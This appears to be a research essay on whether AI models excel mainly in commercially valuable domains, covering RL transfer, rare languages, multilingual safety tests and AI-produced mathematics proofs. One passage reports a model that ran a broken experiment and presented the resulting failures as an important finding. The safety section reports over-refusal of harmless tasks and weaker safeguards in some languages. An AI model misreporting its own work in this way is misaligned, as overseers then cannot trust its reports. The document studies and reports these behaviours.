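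In the controlled experiment, the model trained on all 18,000 tasks matched or beat the single-domain models on their own benchmarks, although only 3,000 of its tasks came from any one domain. A developer could evidently add an unprofitable domain without making the model worse at a profitable one. The developer would still have to pay for the extra tasks and computing power, since the combined set was six times as large as each single-domain set. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the total number of tasks is fixed, so that adding tasks in one domain means removing them from another.

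Specialist models may also keep an advantage on the hardest problems. At 32 billion parameters, the specialist Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5% on the 2024 AIME, and the Guru model scored 34.9%. Again, the range of subjects was not the only difference between the two models.

Transfer also depends on which tasks a developer chooses within a domain. When the Guru team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on mostly harder mathematics problems instead of the full range, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%. But its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming exercises, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%, and its HiTab score fell by three points. Its score on a harder test about tables rose by 3.5 points, so the losses were limited to the easier tests. Companies that train on difficult mathematics to set records may therefore gain less in other domains than they would by training on a wider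 range of problems.

### The same mathematics training in two models

All the models in the Guru experiment came from one family. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compared two families by training Alibaba's Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion) on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions.

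After the mathematics training, Qwen's single-attempt success rate on BoxNet, a reasoning task the original model rarely solved, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. This is a clear case of transfer out of mathematics, but Gemma's rate fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its performance on every task.

The training method also mattered. When the team trained the models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all tasks outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on many of them but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues think Gemma declined more because the solutions were less like its own.

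The team compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers per question each time. They used a language model to group the answers by strategy, such as searching every possibility or deriving a formula. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, but after training all 16 answers used the same one. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers, though it might have appeared occasionally in a larger sample.

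Cheng, Huang and colleagues built a mathematical account on this finding. In their account, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL increases the probability of strategies that earned rewards on similar training problems and reduces that of the others. In the limit, only the best-supported strategies survive, and they keep the same proportions to one another as before. Let S be the surviving strategies and M the ones that work on some new task. If the model carries out its chosen strategy without mistakes, its success rate on the new task after training is

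P(S and M) / P(S)

where both probabilities are those of the model before training. Before training, its success rate was simply P(M).

An invented example shows how the same training could help one model and harm another. Suppose that mathematics problems reward strategies A and B, and that the new task needs A or C. The figures are the percentage of attempts in which each model uses each strategy:

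| Strategy | Rewarded in training | Works on the new task | Model 1 before | Model 1 after | Model 2 before | Model 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 40 | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| B | Yes | No | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| C | No | Yes | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| D | No | No | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Success rate | | | 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 |

Both models start with a success rate of 50% and train on the same mathematics problems. Model 1 already tended to use a strategy that works in both domains. Model 2 relied on a strategy that was never rewarded in mathematics, and it lost that strategy during training.

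Real training is much less drastic, as the modest fall in the number of strategies shows. The theory also relies on strong simplifications, such as assuming that the training problems share no features. The team analysed strategies only in Qwen, so nobody has checked whether this mechanism is what harmed Gemma. Another possible explanation is that Gemma had already been through post-training, while Qwen had only been pretrained, so Gemma may have had more ability to lose.

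Whatever the mechanism, a developer can't infer from good results in a profitable domain whether a model has improved or worsened in an unprofitable one. It needs a benchmark to test the unprofitable domain directly. If the strategy account is right, adding some tasks from the neglected domain to the training should help, because the strategies that work there would then earn rewards too. This fits the Guru finding that performance on logic puzzles and tables improved mainly when the training included them.

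### Leading models at ordinary work

The Guru and Berkeley experiments used small models and fewer than 100,000 tasks, and much larger models trained on far more tasks might transfer better. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can run the same experiment on those laboratories' models. But if a single general ability determined performance on every task, models with equal scores on the general index should do about equally well at work their developers had not specifically targeted.

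According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI tested six models in October 2026 on 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the planning of experiments. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would, a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, where 100% would mean work that Epoch AI would accept from an employee. Mantell and Stewart also give the two similar index scores, 166 and 169, so a single general ability could explain the tie.

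In November, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch AI's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the index. A high general score therefore does not guarantee acceptable work in a particular job.

An overall score can also hide a weak domain. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, yet Kan and colleagues call Astra bad at software engineering. They caution that safety filters lowered both scores, because the models refuse some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Astra's weakness is some evidence against a single ability that determines performance in every domain. It is also hard to explain by commercial incentives alone, because software engineering is among the most lucrative domains.

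In the October results, Hong and colleagues also found that the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that calls for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Although it could write the code for the experiment, it did not notice that the experiment was broken, and it presented the failures as an important finding about the models.

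This pattern is better explained by judgement being hard to check than by its having low commercial value. Employers would pay well for good judgement, but writing a grader for it is difficult. Judgement may also be harder in itself, and these tests can't separate the two explanations. Training in code will probably help less than coding scores suggest in a domain like research, where much of the work is deciding what to try and what a result means.

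### Reasoning transfers better than facts

Most of the evidence for transfer comes from tasks that give the model nearly all the information it needs. A Zebra puzzle contains its own clues, a question about a table comes with the table, and Epoch AI gave the models the background a new employee would receive. A model can do these tasks with general procedures, such as eliminating possibilities or checking each step, which training in a profitable domain can plausibly strengthen.

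Learning one isolated fact does not help a model learn another. In the invented biographies that Gu and colleagues used, for example, learning where one person was born is no help in learning where another was born. The side effects of a rare drug and the result of an obscure experiment are isolated facts too. RL on other subjects also cannot teach a model a fact it never picked up, because the model would hardly ever give the right answer for RL to reinforce. This is consistent with Li's finding that newer models recall few or no more obscure facts than older models of the same size, although reasoning scores have risen a great deal.

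Models know a lot about the original Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old, but less about the sequel, which came out in 2026. In tests, GPT-6 Astra still won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, compared with 17% at the original's. This suggests that a model can play reasonably well without having read much about a particular game. The two rates don't show how much the missing knowledge lowered its win rate, because the sequel's hardest difficulty is easier.

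A model can also look facts up, or a user can include them in the prompt. This makes up for missing knowledge when someone has written the facts down and the model can identify what to search for. It is less useful in a small field where a specialist draws on hundreds of papers at once and has to remember that a relevant result exists before looking for it. A language's vocabulary is an even larger body of mostly arbitrary facts, and a model needs it just to read the question.

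## Rare languages: African and Indian languages compared

Comparing Hindi with Swahili is close to an ideal way to separate the effects of commercial value from those of scarcity, because both languages have little text on the web but their markets differ greatly. Hindi and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English in MADLAD-400, a public collection of web text in more than 400 languages (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, *ATLAS*, 2025). India, where Hindi is the most widely spoken language, is ChatGPT's second-largest market, according to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025). Most Swahili speakers live in East Africa, which has far fewer people who might pay for AI.

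Models should be clearly better in Hindi than in Swahili if developers' effort follows revenue, and about equally good in both if performance depends only on the amount of text. The comparison is rough because the 0.3% figure is only an upper limit, and Hindi may have much more text than Swahili.

### Scores relative to English

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results for 15 languages on Global-MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam questions. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable 5.2 is the most capable of the four models and Haiku 5.5 the cheapest:

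| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Japanese | 97.4 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Korean | 97.0 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | 96.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 94.0 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 87.0 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

Fable, the best model, scores nearly as high as in English even in Yoruba, a language of south-western Nigeria. Haiku, the cheapest, falls further behind, and expressing its score as a percentage of its English score makes the shortfall look smaller than it is. If a model answered 90% of questions correctly in English, it would answer 78% correctly in Yoruba at Haiku's ratio, making more than twice as many mistakes. At Fable's ratio it would make about an eighth more mistakes than in English. People in poor countries are presumably more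 likely to use the cheap models, whose scores differ most between languages.

The gap used to be much wider. In an earlier version of Anthropic's table, the first model listed reached 96.8% in Hindi, 89.8% in Swahili and 80.3% in Yoruba. In a still earlier version, the weakest model listed reached 80.1% in Hindi but only 46.1% in Yoruba, which may have been little better than guessing, because each question has four possible answers. The older tables used a different translation of MMLU, and Anthropic now runs the test with the models' thinking set to maximum effort. Those changes could account for a few points, but probably not for the 18-point rise in Yoruba.

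A high score on this test doesn't show that a model can write good Yoruba, because the model only has to understand a translated exam question and pick an answer. It may have learned the subject from English. The table also leaves out nearly all African languages. *AfroBench* (2023) covers 64 of them with 15 kinds of task, from recognising names in a text to mathematical reasoning, and most of those languages have far less text than Swahili. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) urges developers to report which languages each model supports and how well it performs in each. Until they do, their figures for Swahili and Yoruba are a poor guide to smaller African languages.

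### Market size or scarcity

Hindi led Swahili by 7 points in the earlier table and now leads by 2.6 points on Haiku 5.5 and 0.2 on Fable 5.2. Commercial value and a larger supply of Hindi text could each explain some of that lead. The alphabet can't explain it, because Swahili shares the Latin alphabet with English, which should help Swahili.

The gap between Swahili and Yoruba is wider than the gap between Hindi and Swahili on all of these models. Swahili led Yoruba by 9.5 points in the earlier table, and leads by 7 points on Haiku and 0.7 on Fable. Neither language is likely to bring in much revenue, but Yoruba has much less web text, so scarcity explains its low scores better than market size does. Scarcity does not explain why Hindi scores about as well as Korean and Japanese, which have far more text on the web. Either developers have put extra effort into Hindi, or a model needs only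 a moderate amount of text in a language to pass exams in it.

Scarce text and low demand also have a common cause. English is the language of government and higher education in Nigeria, so many Yoruba speakers who could afford an AI subscription write in English and can use a chatbot in English too. That reduces both the supply of Yoruba text and the revenue from making a model good at Yoruba. The same is true of Hindi to some extent. Hebrew would be a useful third case because it has few speakers but a rich market, and it also falls below the 0.3% limit in MADLAD-400. Anthropic's table doesn't include it.

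The progress in Yoruba is hard to explain by commercial incentives alone. Revenue from Yoruba is unlikely to have grown enough to justify a large programme of work, yet the best model's shortfall fell from about 20% to 1.5%. Larger models and transfer from other languages could have produced most of this improvement without any work specifically on Yoruba. Developers may also have worked on Yoruba because it appears in the tables they publish. If so, languages that appear in no such table would have gained less.

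### What developers have invested

OpenAI gives market size as one reason for its work on Indian languages. In November 2025 it released IndQA, a test of Indian culture and languages, and called India an "obvious starting point" for a series of such tests. It also pointed out that about a billion people in India do not use English as their primary language, and that the country has 22 official languages, at least seven of them with more than 50 million speakers.

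Population is a weak reason for starting with India, because Africa also has more than a billion people, most of whom don't use English as their primary language. A better non-commercial reason is that a developer can reach many people in India through a few large languages, whereas few African languages have 50 million speakers. The other obvious difference is the market. OpenAI calls India its second-largest market but doesn't state whether it means by users or by revenue, and the two could differ a lot in a country where most people cannot pay American prices.

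Building IndQA took more work than translating an exam. OpenAI recruited 261 experts, including journalists, poets and a chess grandmaster, to write 2,278 questions on ten subjects such as food, law and literature. The questions are in ten Indian languages, English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use in conversation. For each question, the experts also wrote an ideal answer and a rubric, which a model uses to grade other models' answers. If each question cost as much as an RL task, at $200 to $2,000, the whole set would have cost $0.5 million to $4.6 million. Any leading developer could easily afford a similar set for African languages.

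IndQA scores can't show how far Indian languages lag behind English, because the questions differ from one language to another and OpenAI kept only those that most of its own strongest models had failed. OpenAI reports that its models have improved significantly in Indian languages but still have substantial room for improvement. IndQA is a test rather than training data, but market size influenced OpenAI's choice of what to measure, and the company hopes that tests of this kind will give laboratories "a north star for improvements", which amounts to proposing them as target benchmarks.

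Anthropic's choice of tests also favours India. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes two multilingual tests, Global-MMLU and MILU, and MILU covers only Indian languages. A forum summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos 5 gives scores of 93.2% on Global-MMLU and 92.9% on MILU. The Fable 5.1 card has no equivalent test for African languages, although AfroBench existed. A lack of commercial interest is not the only possible reason, since some of AfroBench's tasks are probably too simple to tell leading models apart.

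Developers have included African languages in some of their tests. OpenAI had professionals translate the MMLU exam into 14 languages, including two African languages, Swahili and Yoruba, and two Indian ones, Hindi and Bengali. Anthropic used these translations in its earlier tables. That project treated the two regions equally, but when OpenAI moved on to expensive, locally written tests, it began with India.

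### How languages help and hinder one another

A small language gets much of its competence from text in other languages. To measure how much, Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results. For a model with N parameters, the loss in a given language is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. What is new is the definition of D, the effective amount of data. It adds up three sources:

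D = own text + τ₁ · (text in language 1) + τ₂ · (text in language 2) + … + τ · (all remaining text)

Each τ measures how much a token of another language is worth relative to a token of the target language. The formula discounts repeated text as the scaling law from the Apple experiments does, so when a language has little text, further passes over it soon add almost nothing. The monolingual runs showed this slowdown for both Hindi and Swahili.

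Even a small τ matters. Suppose a language has 5 billion tokens of its own, the training run also contains a trillion tokens in other languages, and each of those is worth a hundredth of a token in the language itself. The other languages then contribute the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, twice as much as the language's own text. A developer who adds English text for commercial reasons would also improve the model's performance in this language.

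The formula fits real mixtures fairly well, explaining 82% of the variation in loss on combinations of languages it had not been fitted to. A standard scaling law that leaves out transfer explained 61%, and a version that lumped all the other languages together explained 66%, so it matters which languages the other text is in.

To find out which languages help which, Longpre and colleagues first recorded the loss that a model reached after 42 billion tokens of one language. They then trained a second model on an equal mix of that language and another, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If the second language made no difference, the model would need 84 billion. The transfer score is

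(84 − billions of tokens needed) / 42

so a model that needed only 63 billion would score +0.5, and one that needed 105 billion would score −0.5. They measured 80 pairs of languages directly and estimated the rest of a table of 1,444 from other training results.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, ahead of French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Pairs of languages with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so a shared script typically reduced the interference between two languages but did not remove it. Across all pairs, the benefit one language gave another was almost unrelated to the benefit it received in return.

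These results suggest that investment in Hindi will benefit other Indian languages unevenly. Marathi uses the same script as Hindi, but Tamil, Telugu and Bengali each have their own. Urdu, which is very close to Hindi in speech but uses a form of the Arabic script, had strongly negative scores with all the other languages in the comparison. Many African languages use the Latin alphabet, so they have at least that advantage when a model applies what it has learned from English.

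In other experiments, similarity between languages mattered less. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on groups of Slavic languages and languages in the Cyrillic script, with English, Russian or both as the dominant language. English and Russian helped the smaller languages about equally until the dominant language reached 60% of the data, when Russian became slightly better. Combining the two worked best throughout. A language with very little text of its own seems to need a related language in the training data, while one with a moderate amount can do about as well with English.

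### What an extra language costs the others

A model has limited capacity, so adding languages could make it worse at the ones it already handles, an effect called the curse of multilinguality. If the effect were large, a company would have a commercial reason to leave out small languages even if their text were free.

Longpre and colleagues trained models on different numbers of languages, K, with an equal amount of text in each, and fitted

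L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

where L∞ is the unavoidable loss and D is now the amount of text per language. The exponent φ came out at 0.11, so each added language takes up some capacity. The exponent ψ was −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own as others join it. To go from K languages to 4K without making any of them worse, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, but 3.8 times as much computing power. At this rate, adding one language to a hundred would raise the computing bill by about 1%.

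That estimate assumes that every language gets the same share, which no commercial developer would choose. Foroutan and colleagues tested a more realistic case. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always with 40 billion tokens of English, and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages. In one set of runs, each language's share followed the natural amount of text. In the other, they used temperature sampling, which gives small languages more weight. With their setting, a language with 1,000 times as much text as another gets only about eight times the share. These are the results in English:

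| Other languages | Loss, natural shares | Loss, temperature sampling | Benchmark average, natural shares (%) | Benchmark average, temperature sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

Adding 375 languages at their natural shares did not measurably worsen the model's performance in English. But most of those languages received so little text that the model may have learned hardly anything about them, as the experiments on thresholds for small shares suggest. When temperature sampling gave them more text, the loss rose by 0.03 in English and by an average of up to 0.1 in the larger of the other languages. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this partly to the noisy text available for very small languages, since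 temperature sampling trains the model on more of it. A developer who wants to help such a language has to clean its text as well as raise its weight.

The drop in English performance was larger on the benchmarks, where English scored about six or seven points lower with temperature sampling, even with only 25 other languages. This drop is hard to interpret. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which had more text under natural shares. Yet with 25 languages the English loss was almost the same under both methods, and a model that had learned less useful English should normally have a higher loss. The drop may be specific to the benchmarks used.

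English text does little harm to a model's performance in other languages as long as the model still trains on enough text in them. In a run of 100 billion tokens covering 30 languages, performance in the other languages began to drop only when English passed about 40% of the text. When Foroutan and colleagues kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, an English share of 60% did no harm. The absolute amount of text evidently matters as well as the share. Only 8% of Llama 3's training text was multilingual, but that came to more than a trillion tokens.

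Introducing languages in stages made no lasting difference. Models trained first on English alone, or on English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, temporarily got worse at these languages when the others were added. They ended with about the same loss in the added languages as a model trained on all the languages from the start.

A developer can therefore add a small language with little harm to the model's performance in large ones, provided the small language gets only a small share of the training data. At that share, fear of making English worse is a poor explanation for neglecting the language. The larger obstacle is probably the cost of finding and cleaning text and testing the result, and expected revenue may well decide whether a company pays it.

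Others could do this work, but they would probably need to start from a large developer's model. Longpre and colleagues compared training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on one language with continuing to train an existing multilingual model. Continued training gave better results until the model had trained on between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few African languages have nearly that much text, so a group that wants a better Yoruba model depends on whoever pretrained the multilingual one, whether a company or a public project such as Apertus.

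### Tokenizers and the price of a sentence

Some languages cost more to use because the tokenizer splits their text into more pieces, called tokens. If most of the text used to build the tokenizer is English, common English words get their own vocabulary entries, while a Telugu word may need several. Computers store most Latin letters as one byte and the characters of Indian scripts as three. Many tokenizers split text into single bytes when they have no suitable entry, so one Telugu character can take up to three tokens.

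Developers usually charge by the token. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 50 in another language, a customer pays two and a half times as much to send it in that language. The customer also waits longer for an equivalent reply and can fit only two fifths as much text into the model's context window, the amount it can handle at once. These figures are invented, but the price rises in proportion to the number of tokens with any tokenizer. The customer may also have a lower income, which makes the extra cost a bigger obstacle and reduces the demand that a developer observes.

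The same problem affects training. If a language needs two and a half times as many tokens per sentence as English, a 1% share of the training mixture contains only two fifths as many sentences as the same share would in English. Even with equal shares, the model would get fewer examples of that language's grammar and vocabulary.

A larger vocabulary would help, but it would also increase the memory needed for training. Foroutan and colleagues drew on text in up to 1,834 languages and used an existing tokenizer with 131,000 entries. If the languages shared no entries, an equal division would give each about 71. The team acknowledges that this tokenizer may put the smaller languages at a disadvantage, but judged a special one impractical because its vocabulary would have to be much larger. Longpre and colleagues found that a multilingual vocabulary also increased the computing power needed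 to reach a given loss in one language, most of all in English. A company that earns most of its money in English therefore has a reason to reserve many entries for English.

The tokenizer probably hurts Indian languages more than Swahili, for which it can reuse pieces of Latin-alphabet text. So tokenization can't explain why Hindi scores higher than Swahili. Yoruba also uses the Latin alphabet, but with tone marks and dots under some letters, which many tokenizers handle less efficiently than plain letters.

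### Harmful answers in different languages

Safeguards against misuse can be weaker in some languages than in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports how government institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and other countries measured such differences in two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, across ten languages. The institutes translated up to 699 prompts on subjects such as privacy, crime and intellectual property, and native speakers judged whether each response was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

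On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English score. The differences did not closely follow the amount of text in a language or the size of its market, since scores lagged in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese as well as in Swahili. On privacy, scores were lower in English than in other languages, 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points within a single category of harm, so a Swahili speaker's safety may depend heavily on which developer's model they use.

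The results show that safety can differ by language, but not how large the differences are in today's leading models. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and the models were small by current standards. The results come from a single run in each language, and in most languages only a few people checked the responses.

A model can also appear safe because it handles a language poorly. One of the models answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and many of the Telugu answers were unrelated to the question. The annotator often marked such answers as harmless because they contained nothing dangerous. In one case, a model misread a Japanese pupil's name and school, turned them into an invented "Bank High School", and refused to answer on grounds of privacy. The refusal was appropriate, but the model had not understood the question. If a model's Telugu improves but its safety training does not,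 it could give harmful answers more often because more of its answers would make sense.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly argues that basic grammatical failures often distort the results of multilingual safety tests. Most of these tests also classify responses only as refusal or compliance, so they miss cases in which a model neither refuses nor gives instructions but agrees with a dangerous assumption in the question.

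Languages differ partly because safety training carries over to some better than others. *MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one when both were translated into six languages. The preference was markedly weaker in the languages with less text. Translating the safety training may not solve this. *The Language Barrier* (2024) trained a model on a safety dataset translated into several languages. Training in languages with a lot of text made harmful answers less frequent, but training in languages with little text brought little or no improvement, likely because the model had not learned those languages well enough in pretraining to benefit. If so, a developer that neglects a language in pretraining can't cheaply make its model safe in that language later.

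Results for agents are less clear. The same network of institutes tested whether two models would commit fraud or leak private information when they could use tools such as e-mail (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). The tasks were in nine languages, including Hindi, Telugu and Swahili. One model behaved safely in 46% of cases on average and the other in 23%. Results in English were slightly better overall, but only for one model, and no language was consistently safer across the different kinds of risk. With 156 tasks per model in each language, a difference of less than about ten points between two languages could easily be chance. Refusals of harmless tasks and some technical errors also counted as failures, so these figures don't measure harmful behaviour alone.

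### Graders that cannot read the answer

The government institutes also had language models grade the responses, to see how closely their grades matched those of native speakers. In the first exercise, the grader's verdict on whether a response was acceptable differed from the native speakers' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. The rate in Swahili was no more than 5%, but the grader also made elementary mistakes there, such as failing to recognise a refusal that began with the Swahili for "Sorry, I can't". The most common error across languages was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

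Agents were harder to grade. Seah and colleagues found that one grader disagreed with humans in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. If commercial value determined how reliable graders are, they should have been much more reliable in Hindi than in Swahili. But the graders were general-purpose models, and the developer of one claims support only for English. A laboratory could build a better Hindi grader for internal use without outsiders knowing.

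Unreliable graders weaken RL training. Suppose a grader should score right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, but misjudges a fraction e of each. The average scores of right and wrong answers then differ by 1 − 2e, which is 0.7 if the grader errs 15% of the time and only 0.28 if it errs 36% of the time. At the higher error rate, the model needs many more attempts to learn which answers are better. Disagreement with humans somewhat overstates the graders' errors, because human annotators also disagree with one another.

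How hard a model's answer is to check can therefore depend on the language as well as the task. A program can compare a number with the correct result whether the question was in English or Yoruba, so a developer can train a model on mathematics problems in both. Grading an essay, medical advice or a refusal requires understanding the language, and graders are likely to be worst in the languages with the least text.

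## Pure mathematics and small scientific fields compared

The cost of checking an answer varies even more between fields than between languages, and it is lowest in pure mathematics. Pure mathematics is also the clearest counterexample to the idea that AI models are good at whatever earns money. Almost nobody pays for theorems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about 13 minutes. Yet in November and December 2026, AI settled two of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

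### The Riemann hypothesis and the four-dimensional sphere

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the distribution of the prime numbers to a function now called the zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis is his conjecture that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. In a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), Alpöge said that the discovery came from "working with Claude", Anthropic's model. He published no conventional paper, and the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is more Lean code than people have ever written.

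Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if their points can be matched one to one, continuously in both directions. Smooth geometry also requires the match to be smooth in both directions. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) gives the example of y = x³, which is smooth although its inverse has a vertical tangent at zero. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed a space that matches it continuously but not smoothly. To rule out every possible smooth match at once, it used an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly.

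The model gave two proofs. One counts monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations, and Lean has checked it. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had helped to define in two earlier papers with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich (Morrison, 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). Such a small specialised literature would make up a negligible share of any training mixture, yet the model built on it successfully. The surrounding subject is much larger, so the model was not working from those two papers alone.

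### Why AI companies work on mathematics

Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof within about a day by confirming four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
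2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not some similar one.
4. Every step is valid. Several independent programs, in different programming languages, went through the exported proof.

Formal proof needs a mathematician's judgement to fix the statement, but Lean can then check any number of attempts at proving it, which makes it close to an ideal grader for RL. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and that one independent checker got through the full proof in under 28 minutes. Grading office work for GDPval was far slower, and the experts often disagreed.

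People had to build this grader, though. Anthropic reports that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely autonomously. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Mathematicians had already spent years developing ways to express such proofs in code, including through a community project that began in 2024. Where that groundwork is missing, even mathematics is slow to check. Morrison points out that nobody has yet written a Lean version of the lasagna proof, and calls the existing Lean code for the underlying theory a tiny start. OpenAI also argues in its papers that there are infinitely many of the unusual spheres, but the Lean proof covers only one, and specialists have just begun to examine the rest.

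Mathematics also has plenty of problems, because developers can generate new exercises from old ones, as the Olmo team did, and many questions remain open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counts 722 papers in the batch that OpenAI published in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the public can buy. With so little computing power needed per result, a company can attempt many problems that no customer has asked about.

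Prestige is harder to measure, but the companies act as if it matters. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. OpenAI also plans to pay for workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI.

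OpenAI says that testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop tools for those fields, and that it is working towards releasing the model behind the results. On this account, the theorems demonstrate a future product, and their commercial value is indirect. It comes from reputation and from the hope that mathematical reasoning will carry over to paid work. The Berkeley team's two models gave mixed evidence on whether it does.

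Anthropic's results are hard to explain by targeted investment. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had singled out the company as one that had not invested heavily in advanced mathematics, yet its model then helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The company may have changed its priorities. Anthropic describes an earlier project in which Claude tried to resolve the hypothesis and failed, but found a new result about the zeta function. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the result, and employing them for such work is an investment. But the model's mathematical ability may have come mostly from general improvements paid for by customers who want code.

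Mathematics is therefore a counterexample to the simplest commercial explanation, that models are better at fields that bring in more revenue. Models may still fall behind in fields that have neither customers nor an inexpensive way to grade answers.

### SuperGPQA's thirteen disciplines

*SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 26,529 multiple-choice questions from 285 graduate-level subfields in 13 disciplines. The team wanted to include fields that earlier benchmarks had passed over, such as agriculture and light industry. Experts who held or were working towards a PhD chose the source material, mostly textbooks and problem collections. Students from leading Chinese universities turned it into English questions with nearly ten options on average, so guessing scores about 10%. The team then tested the questions on several models, sent suspicious ones back to experts, and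 removed many that were too easy for the models.

The table gives the average of the ten best models in each discipline, followed by two OpenAI models. The larger is o1 from December 2024. The other is o3-mini, a smaller and newer reasoning model, at its highest effort setting:

| Discipline | Questions needing calculation or formal reasoning (%) | Ten best models (%) | o1 (%) | o3-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
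| Economics | 20.5 | 58.3 | 61.2 | 54.1 |
| Sociology | 2.1 | 57.8 | 64.3 | 46.2 |
| Law | 0.5 | 56.9 | 63.9 | 45.7 |
| Philosophy | 0.3 | 55.6 | 61.4 | 51.0 |
| Science | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Medicine | 3.3 | 54.4 | 62.3 | 51.7 |
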